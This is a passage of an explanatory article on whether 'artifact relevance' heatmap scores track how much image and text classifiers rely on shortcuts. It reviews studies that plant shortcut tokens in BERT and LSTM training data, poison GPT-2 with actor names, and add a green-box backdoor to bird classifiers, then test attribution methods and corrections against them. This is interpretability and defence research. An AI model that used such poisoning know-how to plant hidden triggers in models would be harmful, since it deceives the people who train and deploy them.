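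These criticisms don't come from independent groups. Haufe co-authored the watermark study, both papers by Wilming and colleagues, and the work on the breakfast example and PatternLocal. But Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the inventors of LRP, co-authored the 2021 paper, which found that most of the methods it tested, including LRP, failed to separate suppressors from informative features.

### How far the watermark result reaches

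Clark and colleagues don't report how much the networks' outputs changed when the watermark appeared, which is the biggest gap in their study. They ran every network on both copies of each test photograph, so the comparison would have been simple. The high scores for the balanced networks and the networks trained without watermarks don't indicate a learned shortcut, but without this comparison we can't tell whether those networks still relied on the watermark.

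The AUC figures suggest that the watermark did affect the output of the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUC was 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 with balanced watermarks and 0.85 with class-linked ones. If the watermark had pushed the output towards "dog", AUC would have risen on the class-linked test, because most of its watermarks are on dogs. It fell, so the watermark probably pushed the output towards "cat". These networks had never learned to ignore the watermark's bright edges, and their high heatmap scores may be partly accurate.

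The balanced networks had an AUC of 0.89 on all three test sets, so the watermark is unlikely to have had a large, consistent effect on their outputs. They may still have responded to it slightly, in ways that varied from picture to picture, or used some of its pixels to cancel the effect of others. Cancellation would produce both positive and negative attributions, so a signed score might have separated the balanced networks from the class-linked ones more clearly than absolute values did.

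The result also may not carry over to other networks and methods. These networks had only three convolutional layers and were trained on 6,720 photographs. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, the plain gradient or occlusion. Three of the five methods they tested are closely related, since integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε all roughly multiply gradients by pixel values, so their near-identical scores are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The watermark was also a fairly weak shortcut, since a classifier that used nothing else would reach an AUC of 0.80, less than the networks achieved from the animals alone. A stronger shortcut might widen the gap in scores, although the same pattern appeared with the lightness shortcut, which was stronger.

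An older experiment includes a direct check on what each network needs, which Clark and colleagues' design lacks. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

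Both networks receive the same picture, so if a dog gets more attribution in one than in the other, its edges and brightness can't be the reason. Yang and Kim used this difference to grade attribution methods, and found that some were more likely than others to give high attribution to objects that mattered less. Removing the object made the scene network more confident on most of the pictures it classified correctly. The object didn't help that network, but it still affected the output, so a heatmap that gave it no attribution would have been wrong.

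## Does the score work for words and tokens?

Words have no brightness or edges, so the main cause that Clark and colleagues proposed for the watermark's high scores does not apply to text. The artifact mask is also exact. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and experimenters who insert a word know which tokens belong to it, so they do not have to draw an outline.

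Artifact relevance uses the same formula for text, with tokens in place of pixels, and it still needs a correction for size. Suppose a planted word is one token and gets 12% of the absolute attribution. Its area-normalised score is 2.4 in a 20-token sentence and 24 in a 200-token review.

A text model represents each token as a vector of hundreds of numbers, called its embedding, and gradient methods give a value to each of those numbers. A heatmap needs one value per token, so these values have to be combined, much like the three colour channels of a pixel. One option is to average them. Another is to take their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A third, called gradient times input, is to take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which multiplies each gradient value by the matching embedding value and adds up the results.

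Here is a made-up text with two tokens and embeddings of only two numbers:

| | Planted word | Ordinary word | Planted word's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | |
| Gradient | (3, −3) | (1, 1) | |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| L2 norm | 4.2 | 1.4 | 75% |
| Dot product | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The output is very sensitive to the planted word, but two of the three reductions hide this because the positive and negative values cancel.

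### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested which choices work by using models whose shortcut they knew. They trained LSTMs, which read a text token by token, and BERT models, which are transformers. The texts came from SST2 (sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic).

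They made the shortcuts from invented tokens that never occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** one marker means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the marker determines the label only if a third token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token versions imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the "3" means little without the rest.

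To plant a shortcut, Bastings and colleagues copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions and set the label to match the tokens, whatever the text said. Adding these copies to the original data made it 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't rely on a single token.

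They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut, using a test set where every text contained it. The models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%. The accuracy must come from the planted artifact, as with the bird photographs that Zhou and colleagues relabelled at random.

Finally, they ranked the tokens in each text by attribution and computed precision, which is the same as relevance rank accuracy for images: the fraction of a k-token shortcut that appears among the k highest-ranked tokens. The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets:

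| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
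| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient finds nearly every planted token, while its mean finds fewer than half. For the LSTM, the L2 norm often finds only one token of a pair. Gradient times input is one of the worst methods for BERT and one of the best for the LSTM.

An attribution method that finds an easy shortcut can still do poorly on a harder one. On IMDB, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for the LSTM's single-token shortcut but only 0.35 for its token-in-context shortcut.

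Integrated gradients depend on the baseline, as they do for images. For BERT's single-token shortcut on IMDB, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.28 with the padding token. Results also depended on whether integrated gradients explained the logit or the probability, but this choice made little difference for the other gradient methods. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit times a factor that is the same for every token, so the ranking of tokens can't change. Integrated gradients average over several points where this factor differs, so their ranking can change.

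Precision depends on how tokens rank, not on their share of the attribution, so a planted token could rank first in a 200-token review with only 3% of the attribution. Ranking and share also diverged in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), where nearly half of the positive attribution fell on words typical of the relation that a probe was predicting, but the rank correlation between a word's attribution and how typical it was was only about 0.1.

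The other gap is that all the tested models relied on the planted tokens. The experiment therefore measures misses but not false alarms.

### Planted names and harmless names

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) included a check for false alarms. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put one actor's name into a few positive training reviews and another's into a few negative ones. Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, but that was enough to lower the model's accuracy when the names were swapped into other reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor's name to 54% with the name planted in negative reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the name planted in positive reviews.

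They then took 1,000 positive reviews and tested each one twice, once with the "negative" actor and once with a random name that the model had no reason to link to a label. Since the model and the rest of the review are the same, a good attribution method should score the "negative" actor's name higher than the random one. LIME and the researchers' own method both separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. The researchers' method finds the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens) that push the output towards one label, and credits the tokens they copy from. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that if the model gathers information about a whole sentence at the full stop, their method would credit the full stop.

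Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied hate-speech classifiers using words already in the data, those in online comments that refer to race, gender or religion. They replaced these words in each comment with words for another group and recorded the change in the model's predicted probability. They then tested whether the change was larger when the original words had more attribution. The L2 norm tracked the change much better than the mean did, for both BERT and the newer Qwen3-4B. For comments about race, they split Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves by the L2 norm of the gradient on these words. Swapping the words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half.

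But these are raw attributions. Wang and colleagues also tried normalising them, as artifact relevance does, and found that the raw values worked best. This is possibly because when a model is almost certain, all the gradients of its probability are small and swapping any word has little effect. The raw attributions would then be small too, but dividing by their total removes this information. If so, part of their result reflects how certain the model was rather than how much it relied on the identity words in particular.

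### LRP and leave-one-out

In a transformer, attention updates each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors called values. Both the weights and the values depend on the tokens, so LRP needs a new rule for dividing relevance between them. One version, AttnLRP, gives half to each, while another, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and gives all the relevance to the values.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that splitting relevance in half can give different answers for the same function. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so that y is 24. A network can multiply the first two inputs first or the last two:

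| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If x₃ were the artifact, its artifact relevance would be 50% in one network and 25% in the other, although both give the same output for every input. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks.

The researchers also compared attribution methods with leave-one-out, which hides one token at a time and records how far the logit falls. It is the text version of occlusion. These are the average correlations for BERT:

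| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights from layer to layer and ignores the rest of the network.

These correlations are low, but they cover every token in the text. A method could order the unimportant words badly and still put a planted word first. Hiding a token can also produce an unusual text, as You and colleagues concede, so leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. CP-LRP's advantage may be limited to this test. When the researchers removed many tokens in order of attribution, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP on IMDB. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that the two methods performed about equally well at explaining the mistakes of large language models.

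### Models that write text

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token it has written becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured where the attribution goes, using integrated gradients on a small open model and 120 factual questions:

| Part of the input | Share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|
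| Tokens that mark the format of the chat | 36% |
| The model's own answer so far | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |

Much of the 36% fell on the start-of-text token, which has no content, so the score depends heavily on the denominator. If a misleading hint in the question gets 5% of all attribution, it has 20% of the attribution to the question, and either figure could be called its artifact relevance.

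The choice of output also matters more than in a two-class model. Nguyen compared how the prompt tokens ranked when the output was the logit, the probability or the log probability of the same generated token. The rank correlations were only between 0.47 and 0.62.

A token's position can distort the score, much as visual salience can. Attention flow, a common method, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from each token to the answer. Earlier tokens have more routes to the answer. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) found that for 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the scored tokens exactly by position, with the earliest highest, regardless of what they were. An artifact near the start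 of a prompt would get a high score even if the model ignored it. Comparing its score with that of a neutral word in the same place, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with names, would reveal this.

Jin and colleagues' own method scores each token by its single strongest route to the answer. In prompts where the model had to look up a letter in a list, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.63 with the effect of replacing tokens, compared with 0.18 to 0.33 for gradient times input. The effects of two different random replacements for the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71 in these prompts, so a correlation of 1 is not a realistic target. Jin and colleagues tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the important tokens were facts that the models were supposed to use.

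To test a heatmap on artifacts in a chatbot's prompt, researchers need some prompts where a cue is known to affect the answer and others where it is known to have little or no effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a way to find both. The method adds a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a check mark next to one option, to multiple-choice exam questions and chooses at random which option the cue favours. The model answers each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it. The model counts as relying on the cue if the cue makes the favoured answer at least 50 percentage points more common, and as not relying on it if the difference is at most 15 points.

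### Cues that are not words

Like brightness and blur in images, some artifacts in text have no location, so artifact relevance doesn't apply to them. Two examples are a sentence's length and the number of words it shares with another sentence.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test such cues without a heatmap. In their main task, a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposes cues, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They use statistical tests to keep the cues associated with a label in the training data. They then screen each cue on sentence pairs where it is present but its associated label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue, it may be using the cue.

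To confirm this, GPT-4o rewrites some of the texts to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. The code checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The cue counts as confirmed if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably.

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same sentence pairs. The cue they didn't confirm for either model had one of the strongest correlations in the data. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but removing this cue had no reliable effect.

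In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, six did not keep the correct label. When a text contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together by default, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of each cue.

The method also confirmed none of the 13 cues it tested in film reviews, most of which were probably ordinary sentiment words. The classifier may still use a word like "awful". A rewrite that removes the word has to leave the review negative, so the classifier can rely on the other negative words.

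## What happens to the score when a model is corrected?

If artifact relevance tracks reliance, it should fall a lot when a correction makes a model stop using the artifact and barely change when the correction fails. Some papers report enough other measurements to check this. Most of them belong to Reveal to Revise, a framework from Berlin for repeatedly finding an artifact, representing it inside the network, revising the network and evaluating it again.

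For the last step, Pahde and colleagues take four measurements. The first two are accuracy on a clean test set and on a copy with the artifact in every image. For example, they trained a ResNet50 network on skin photographs with a black microscope circle in 20% of the melanoma images. It classified 87% of the clean test images correctly but 28% of the copies with the circle, because the circle made it diagnose melanoma in 85% of non-melanoma lesions. The third measurement is artifact relevance, computed with LRP. The fourth is ΔTCAV, which uses the network's activations instead of the pixels.

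### A direction that stands for the artifact

ΔTCAV and the corrections below all need a concept activation vector, the kind of direction also used earlier to help draw artifact masks. Let v be this vector, scaled to length 1. Its direction usually comes from the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate the activations of images with and without the artifact. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) object in *Navigating Neural Space* that the classifier also gives weight to unrelated directions that help it cancel noise, as linear models do with suppressor variables. They propose using the mean activation of images with the artifact minus the mean of those without it.

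Bareeva and colleagues tested both options by adding a green box to rendered pictures of birds and measuring how the activations of a ResNet18 changed. The difference of means had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the actual change, compared with 0.10 for the classifier's weights.

Given v, the sensitivity of one image is the rate at which the logit f changes as the layer's activations a move along v:

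s(x) = ∇f(a) · v

TCAV is the fraction of artifact images with a positive s(x), and ΔTCAV = |TCAV − 0.5|. ΔTCAV ranges from 0 to 0.5, and Pahde and colleagues read 0 as no sensitivity. But ΔTCAV depends only on the sign of s(x), not its size. If s(x) is +5 for half the images and −5 for the other half, ΔTCAV is 0, even though moving along v changes every logit. If s(x) is only +0.001 for every image, ΔTCAV is 0.5, the maximum.

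### Projecting the direction out, or penalising it

P-ClArC, short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation, needs no retraining. It edits the activations while the network runs:

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

Here z is the mean activation of images without the artifact. The formula removes vᵀ(a − z), the image's distance from that mean along v. If clean skin photographs average 2 along the direction for bright reflections, a photograph with a reflection might move from 7 to 2. A clean photograph of pale skin at 4 would also move to 2, and lose any other information the network encoded along that direction. Bareeva and colleagues found that pale skin and white patches activate this direction strongly.

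A reactive version is meant to limit such damage by editing the activations only when a condition is met. The condition can be that the network predicts a class linked to the artifact, that a linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations, or both.

RR-ClArC (the first two letters stand for "Right Reason") fine-tunes the network with an added penalty:

loss = classification loss + λ (∇f(a) · v)²

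RR-ClArC's penalty is the square of s(x), so it trains the network towards what ΔTCAV is supposed to detect. A low ΔTCAV is therefore weaker evidence after RR-ClArC than after a method that doesn't train for it.

### Circles and timestamps

These are the results for the ResNet50 network and the microscope circle:

| Correction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with circle | Artifact relevance | ΔTCAV |
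|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 28% | 55% | 0.17 |
| P-ClArC | 82% | 59% | 44% | 0.07 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% | 60% | 42% | 0.07 |
| RR-ClArC | 86% | 76% | 42% | 0.00 |

After correction with RR-ClArC, about three quarters of the original emphasis on the circle remains when measured by artifact relevance, but none remains when measured by ΔTCAV. The gap between the two accuracies shrank from 59 points to 10, which suggests that the correction removed most of the reliance but perhaps not all.

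Part of the remaining 42% may be relevance that any network would give a large black region with a sharp edge. Pahde and colleagues trained a network on the same collection of photographs without showing it the circle, but they don't publish its artifact relevance, so we don't know whether it would score close to 42% or far below. Another part may be real reliance, given the 10-point gap. But that gap is ambiguous, because the black surround can hide skin and may lower accuracy somewhat even in a network that ignores it. A score of 42% can't have a fixed meaning, since reactive P-ClArC ends at the same score with 16 points less accuracy on images with the circle.

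Pahde and colleagues also corrected a VGG16 network, and repeated the experiment with timestamps in images of the digestive tract. All twelve combinations of network, artifact and correction method in the ClArC family lowered the score and raised accuracy on images with the artifact. So the direction of change was right every time. The ranking of the methods was not:

| Network and artifact | Relevance, reactive P-ClArC | Relevance, RR-ClArC | Accuracy with artifact, reactive P-ClArC | Accuracy with artifact, RR-ClArC |
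|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, circle | 42% | 42% | 60% | 76% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 19% | 34% | 92% | 96% |
| VGG16, circle | 21% | 28% | 59% | 64% |
| VGG16, timestamp | 7% | 13% | 89% | 95% |

RR-ClArC had higher accuracy than the other method in all four rows, but its artifact relevance was never lower. Choosing the method with lower artifact relevance would have meant picking the less accurate one in three rows, and the two methods tied on relevance in the fourth.

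ΔTCAV isn't reliable in such cases either. P-ClArC raised ResNet50's accuracy on the brightened chest X-rays from 44% to 76%, but ΔTCAV only fell from 0.33 to 0.30. The opposite happened with vision transformers, for which Pahde and colleagues report the sensitivity itself. RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's sensitivity to the timestamp from 0.45 to 0.00, but its accuracy on images with timestamps stayed at 42%. Artifact relevance also stayed at 21%, so the heatmap score in that experiment correctly indicated that the model hadn't improved, despite the drop in sensitivity.

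*Navigating Neural Space* reports a case where a model's behaviour changed but its score hardly did. The experimenters put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in the training data and corrected three networks with RR-ClArC, using several methods to find v. With the difference of means, ResNet18's accuracy on images with timestamps rose from 54% to 73% and its clean accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to 3. Artifact relevance fell only from 30% to 28%, so someone looking at that score alone would conclude that the correction had failed. For VGG16, the same procedure cut relevance from 62% to 26%.

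### Birds with a green box

Bareeva and colleagues built a backdoor, an artifact that makes a network give one particular answer. They rendered pictures of two kinds of bird, class 0 and class 1. In a third of the class 0 training pictures, they added a green box to the background and changed the label to class 1. In testing, a network gets a picture with the box right if it still answers class 0.

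| Network and correction | Clean pictures right | Box pictures right | Artifact relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, none | 98.8% | 12.1% | 28.6% |
| ResNet18, P-ClArC | 40.1% | 100% | 17.9% |
| ResNet18, reactive, if box detected | 97.6% | 97.0% | 18.0% |
| VGG16, none | 98.8% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| VGG16, P-ClArC | 59.9% | 0% | 11.8% |
| VGG16, reactive, if class 1 predicted | 98.8% | 27.3% | 11.3% |
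| VGG16, reactive, if box detected | 95.2% | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, none | 99.4% | 6.1% | 37.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, P-ClArC | 91.6% | 3.0% | 24.8% |

Plain P-ClArC lowered the score by a third to a half in all three networks. Accuracy on pictures with the box rose to 100% in one network, but fell to 0% in another and from 6.1% to 3.0% in the third.

These percentages are based on few pictures. The test set had 100 birds of each class, and the results are consistent with 33 pictures having the box and 167 not having it. If so, each picture with the box changes the percentage by about three points, and the drop from 6.1% to 3.0% is a drop from two correct answers to one. The uncorrected VGG16 would have answered nine of the 33 correctly, which is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 44%.

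The split also explains the two extreme results. If all 33 box pictures show class 0 birds, the clean pictures show 67 birds of class 0 and 100 of class 1. A network that always answers class 0 would then get 40.1% of the clean pictures and all the box pictures right, while one that always answers class 1 would get 59.9% of the clean pictures and none of the box pictures right. These are the accuracies of ResNet18 and VGG16, respectively, after P-ClArC, and the published F1 scores match too. Neither network's answer seems to depend on the box any more, or on the bird. ResNet18 would have looked like a complete success in an evaluation that measured only artifact relevance and accuracy on the box pictures.

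Bareeva and colleagues trace this damage to the direction v. In ResNet18, clean pictures of class 1 lie far along v, presumably because the network learned the box as another sign of class 1. Removing v therefore also removes much of what identifies the bird.

The reactive version worked well for ResNet18 when the correction was applied only if a classifier detected the box. The corrected network gets nearly everything right, yet its artifact relevance is 18.0%, almost the same as the 17.9% for the network that always answers class 0.

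EfficientNet-B0 is a more straightforward failure. Its score fell by a third after P-ClArC, but it still classifies 32 of the 33 pictures with the box as class 1, even though it can still distinguish the birds in clean pictures.

In VGG16, one reactive correction halved the score without changing any predictions. It applied P-ClArC only when the network predicted class 1. Since P-ClArC makes this network predict class 1 for every picture, those predictions could not change, and accuracy stayed the same. The correction may have reduced the box's influence on the logit, but the box still determines the prediction in as many cases as before.

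The other reactive version of VGG16 has the lowest score of that network's five variants, and it misclassifies eight more box pictures than the uncorrected network. It detects the box and edits the activations, which pushes the prediction towards class 1, much as the backdoor did.

Artifact relevance fell in all twelve combinations of the three networks and four versions of P-ClArC (plain, and reactive with either condition or both). Accuracy on pictures with the box rose in four, fell in four and stayed the same in four, so on this task a fall in the score did not show whether the correction had worked.

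Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that P-ClArC did not reduce the backdoor's effect in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Their main claim is that reactive correction protects performance on clean images, and the evidence is strong. A second task used ten kinds of bird and ten background objects, each of which appeared with only one kind of bird. Plain P-ClArC removed ten directions at once and reduced ResNet18's clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, while the reactive version, which depends on the predicted class, kept it at 93.3%. Both versions lowered artifact relevance from 5.2% to 3.8%.

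### Where the score and the behaviour agree

Bareeva and colleagues also superimposed a bright reflection on every image in a test set of skin photographs. For VGG16, the score and accuracy agree almost perfectly:

| Correction of VGG16 | Accuracy with reflection | Artifact relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 46.3% |
| Reactive, both conditions | 27.4% | 38.7% |
| Reactive, if reflection detected | 27.6% | 38.6% |
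| Reactive, by predicted class | 47.7% | 27.2% |
| P-ClArC | 56.8% | 21.1% |

Each drop in relevance comes with a rise in accuracy. The relationship is weaker for the F1 score averaged over the eight diagnoses. By that measure, the version that depends on the predicted class scores higher than plain P-ClArC (32.1 against 24.3), probably because P-ClArC favours the most common diagnosis.

The other two networks didn't show the same pattern. In ResNet18, relevance ended at about 19% with both plain P-ClArC and the class-based version, but plain P-ClArC lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 45.1%, while the class-based version raised it to 59.5%. In EfficientNet-B0, P-ClArC reduced relevance from 22.2% to 19.4% but left the network with the accuracy and F1 score of one that classifies every lesion as an ordinary mole.

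Heart recordings provide a better case for the score. Pahde and colleagues added constant noise to the first second of one channel in half of the training recordings with an enlarged left ventricle. With the noise present, the uncorrected network wrongly diagnosed this condition in 43% of the test recordings without it. RR-ClArC reduced this rate to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%. The share of relevance on the first second fell from 48% to 26% and 28%, respectively. The recordings last ten seconds, so both shares are still more than two and a half times the 10% expected if relevance were spread evenly over time. ΔTCAV, which should have fallen, rose slightly from 0.06 to 0.09 and 0.10. In the same experiment, a method that penalises input gradients on the artifact raised the share of relevance to 57% but lowered the rate of wrong diagnoses to 32%.

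### How complete are corrections?

Whether a low score is reassuring depends partly on how often corrections succeed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods on ResNet18 networks and judged the results without heatmaps. It divided the test images into four groups, by class and by the presence or value of the artifact, and recorded accuracy in each. The group with the lowest accuracy usually consists of images where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

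The training data were deliberately difficult. In most of the datasets, only 1,000 images were available for training and validation, and in the versions shown here (apart from the egg follicles) the artifact matched the class in 98% of them. These are the accuracies in the worst group:

| Task and artifact | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square, background brightness | 1.8% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
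| Smiling or not, boldness of a watermark | 7.3% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| Healthy or cancerous tissue, hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| Stage of egg follicles, their size | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Both methods helped, but after either one the smile detector was still wrong at least about two thirds of the time in its worst group. Partial correction seems normal when data are this scarce. P-ClArC may even look better here than it would in its plain form, because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the layers after the projection.

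Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't use a direction v, did best most often. It generates altered images that change the network's answer, uses a teacher to check whether the true class has also changed, and adds the images where it hasn't to the training data. It reached 51.2% in the worst group of the smile task. Bender is one of the method's developers. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, and a real user might need an expert instead.

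Some of the variation between methods is probably luck, because Delzer and Bender chose the settings using a validation set with only two images from each of the rarest groups. The results also depended on the artifact labels. With correct labels, RR-ClArC averaged 68.7% accuracy over the four groups of the smile task. The average dropped to 57.0% when Delzer and Bender instead took the labels from clusters of heatmaps, the technique that had exposed the padding around aeroplanes. Only six of the 30 unsmiling faces that the clusters marked as having a bold watermark actually had one.

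## How can the score fall while the model still uses the artifact?

In one of Bareeva and colleagues' bird networks, a correction halved artifact relevance without changing any predictions. We can use small functions to explain how this happens, because we can work out by hand both the heatmap and the model's output without the artifact. In the examples below, f is a network's logit for melanoma, a is the strength of the artifact in the photograph, and t is the strength of the visible signs of a tumour. Both a and t are 0 when the feature is absent and, unless an example gives another number, 1 when it is present.

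### The rest of the heatmap can grow

Suppose the uncorrected network computes f = 2a + 2t. For a linear function, integrated gradients and SHAP with a baseline of zero both give each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its value. A photograph with both features (a = t = 1) has an attribution of 2 on the artifact and 2 on the tumour, so artifact relevance is 50%. After correction, the network computes f = 2a + 8t. The attributions are now 2 and 8, so artifact relevance falls to 20%, but adding the artifact still raises the logit by 2.

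How much this matters depends on the photograph. If the logit for "benign" is always 4, the corrected network gives these probabilities of melanoma:

| Signs of a tumour | Without artifact | With artifact | Artifact relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (t = 0) | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Faint (t = 0.5) | 50% | 88% | 33% |
| Clear (t = 1) | 98% | 99.8% | 20% |

The fall in the score is meaningful, because a network that responds more strongly to tumours will get more of the clear cases right regardless of the artifact. But the score would be lowest on a test set of clear cases, while the artifact has its largest effect on faint ones.

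Noise can also increase the heatmap's total. If retraining scatters another 6 units over the background of the original example, the artifact's share drops from 2/4 to 2/10. The area-normalised score has the same weakness because it also divides by the whole heatmap. Conversely, if a correction shrinks the function to f = 0.2a + 0.2t, the artifact has a tenth of its former effect on the logit, but its share is still 50%.

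### Saturation

Now let f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a). The output rises from 0 to 1 as a goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the artifact is strong, with a = 2, a slight change to it doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. But removing the artifact takes the output from 1 to 0. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses a similar example, which it credits to the inventors of integrated gradients.

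Saturation lowers the artifact's share only if it affects the artifact more than the rest of the image. When the whole output saturates, all the gradients shrink by the same factor, which cancels out of the share. But suppose the network computes f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) + 0.5t, where a is the strength of the artifact and t that of the tumour. At a = 2 and t = 1, the gradient is 0 for the artifact and 0.5 for the tumour. The artifact's share is then 0%, although removing the artifact lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5. A correction could produce this result by making the network more sensitive to the artifact, so that a strong artifact exceeds the level at which its contribution stops growing.

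Integrated gradients handle this case well. As a goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the artifact's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the effect of removing it. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) compared methods on text networks with known inner workings. In a nearly saturated network, gradient times input produced heatmaps of all zeros, while integrated gradients were much more resistant to saturation. LRP also had problems with saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT partly to address saturation. Instead of using the gradient, DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

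Occlusion can miss the artifact in a related function, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − t). When the artifact and the tumour are both present, covering either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough, so an occlusion heatmap is zero for both. Yet adding the artifact to a photograph of healthy skin raises the output from 0 to 1.

### A black artifact on a black baseline

Integrated gradients have a blind spot of their own, since a pixel that matches the baseline gets no attribution.

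Let b be the brightness of the artifact's region, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let the model's output be f = 3(1 − b). A black artifact gives an output of 3, and painting it white gives 0. With a black baseline, the black artifact's attribution is (0 − 0) × (−3) = 0. The baseline image in effect already contains the artifact, so its output is also 3 and the attributions still add up correctly.

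Suppose a network recognises rulers by their pale plastic, and retraining meant to correct this makes it recognise them by their black tick marks instead. With a black baseline, the score could fall because the ruler loses nearly all of its attribution, even though it still influences the network as much as before.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends checking that the baseline has an output near zero, so the output of 3 in the example above would be a warning. But the paper also suggests that a black image can stand for the absence of objects, which is a poor assumption if the network relies on black pixels. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejected a black baseline for skin photographs because melanomas are often dark and would get almost no attribution. A black baseline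 could also make the artifact's score too low for a black microscope circle and too high for a pale ruler next to a dark melanoma.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant baseline makes pixels of its own colour seem unimportant, so choosing another colour creates the same problem for artifacts of that colour. The paper instead uses many real images as baselines and averages the results. If the region has an average brightness of 0.6 in those images, the black artifact gets an attribution of (0 − 0.6) × (−3) = 1.8.

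Gradient times input and LRP have no explicit baseline, but according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), we can interpret both as using a baseline of zero. Many image networks receive pixel values with the average colour subtracted, so zero represents the average colour rather than black. In those networks, artifacts close to the average colour are the ones at risk of a misleadingly low score.

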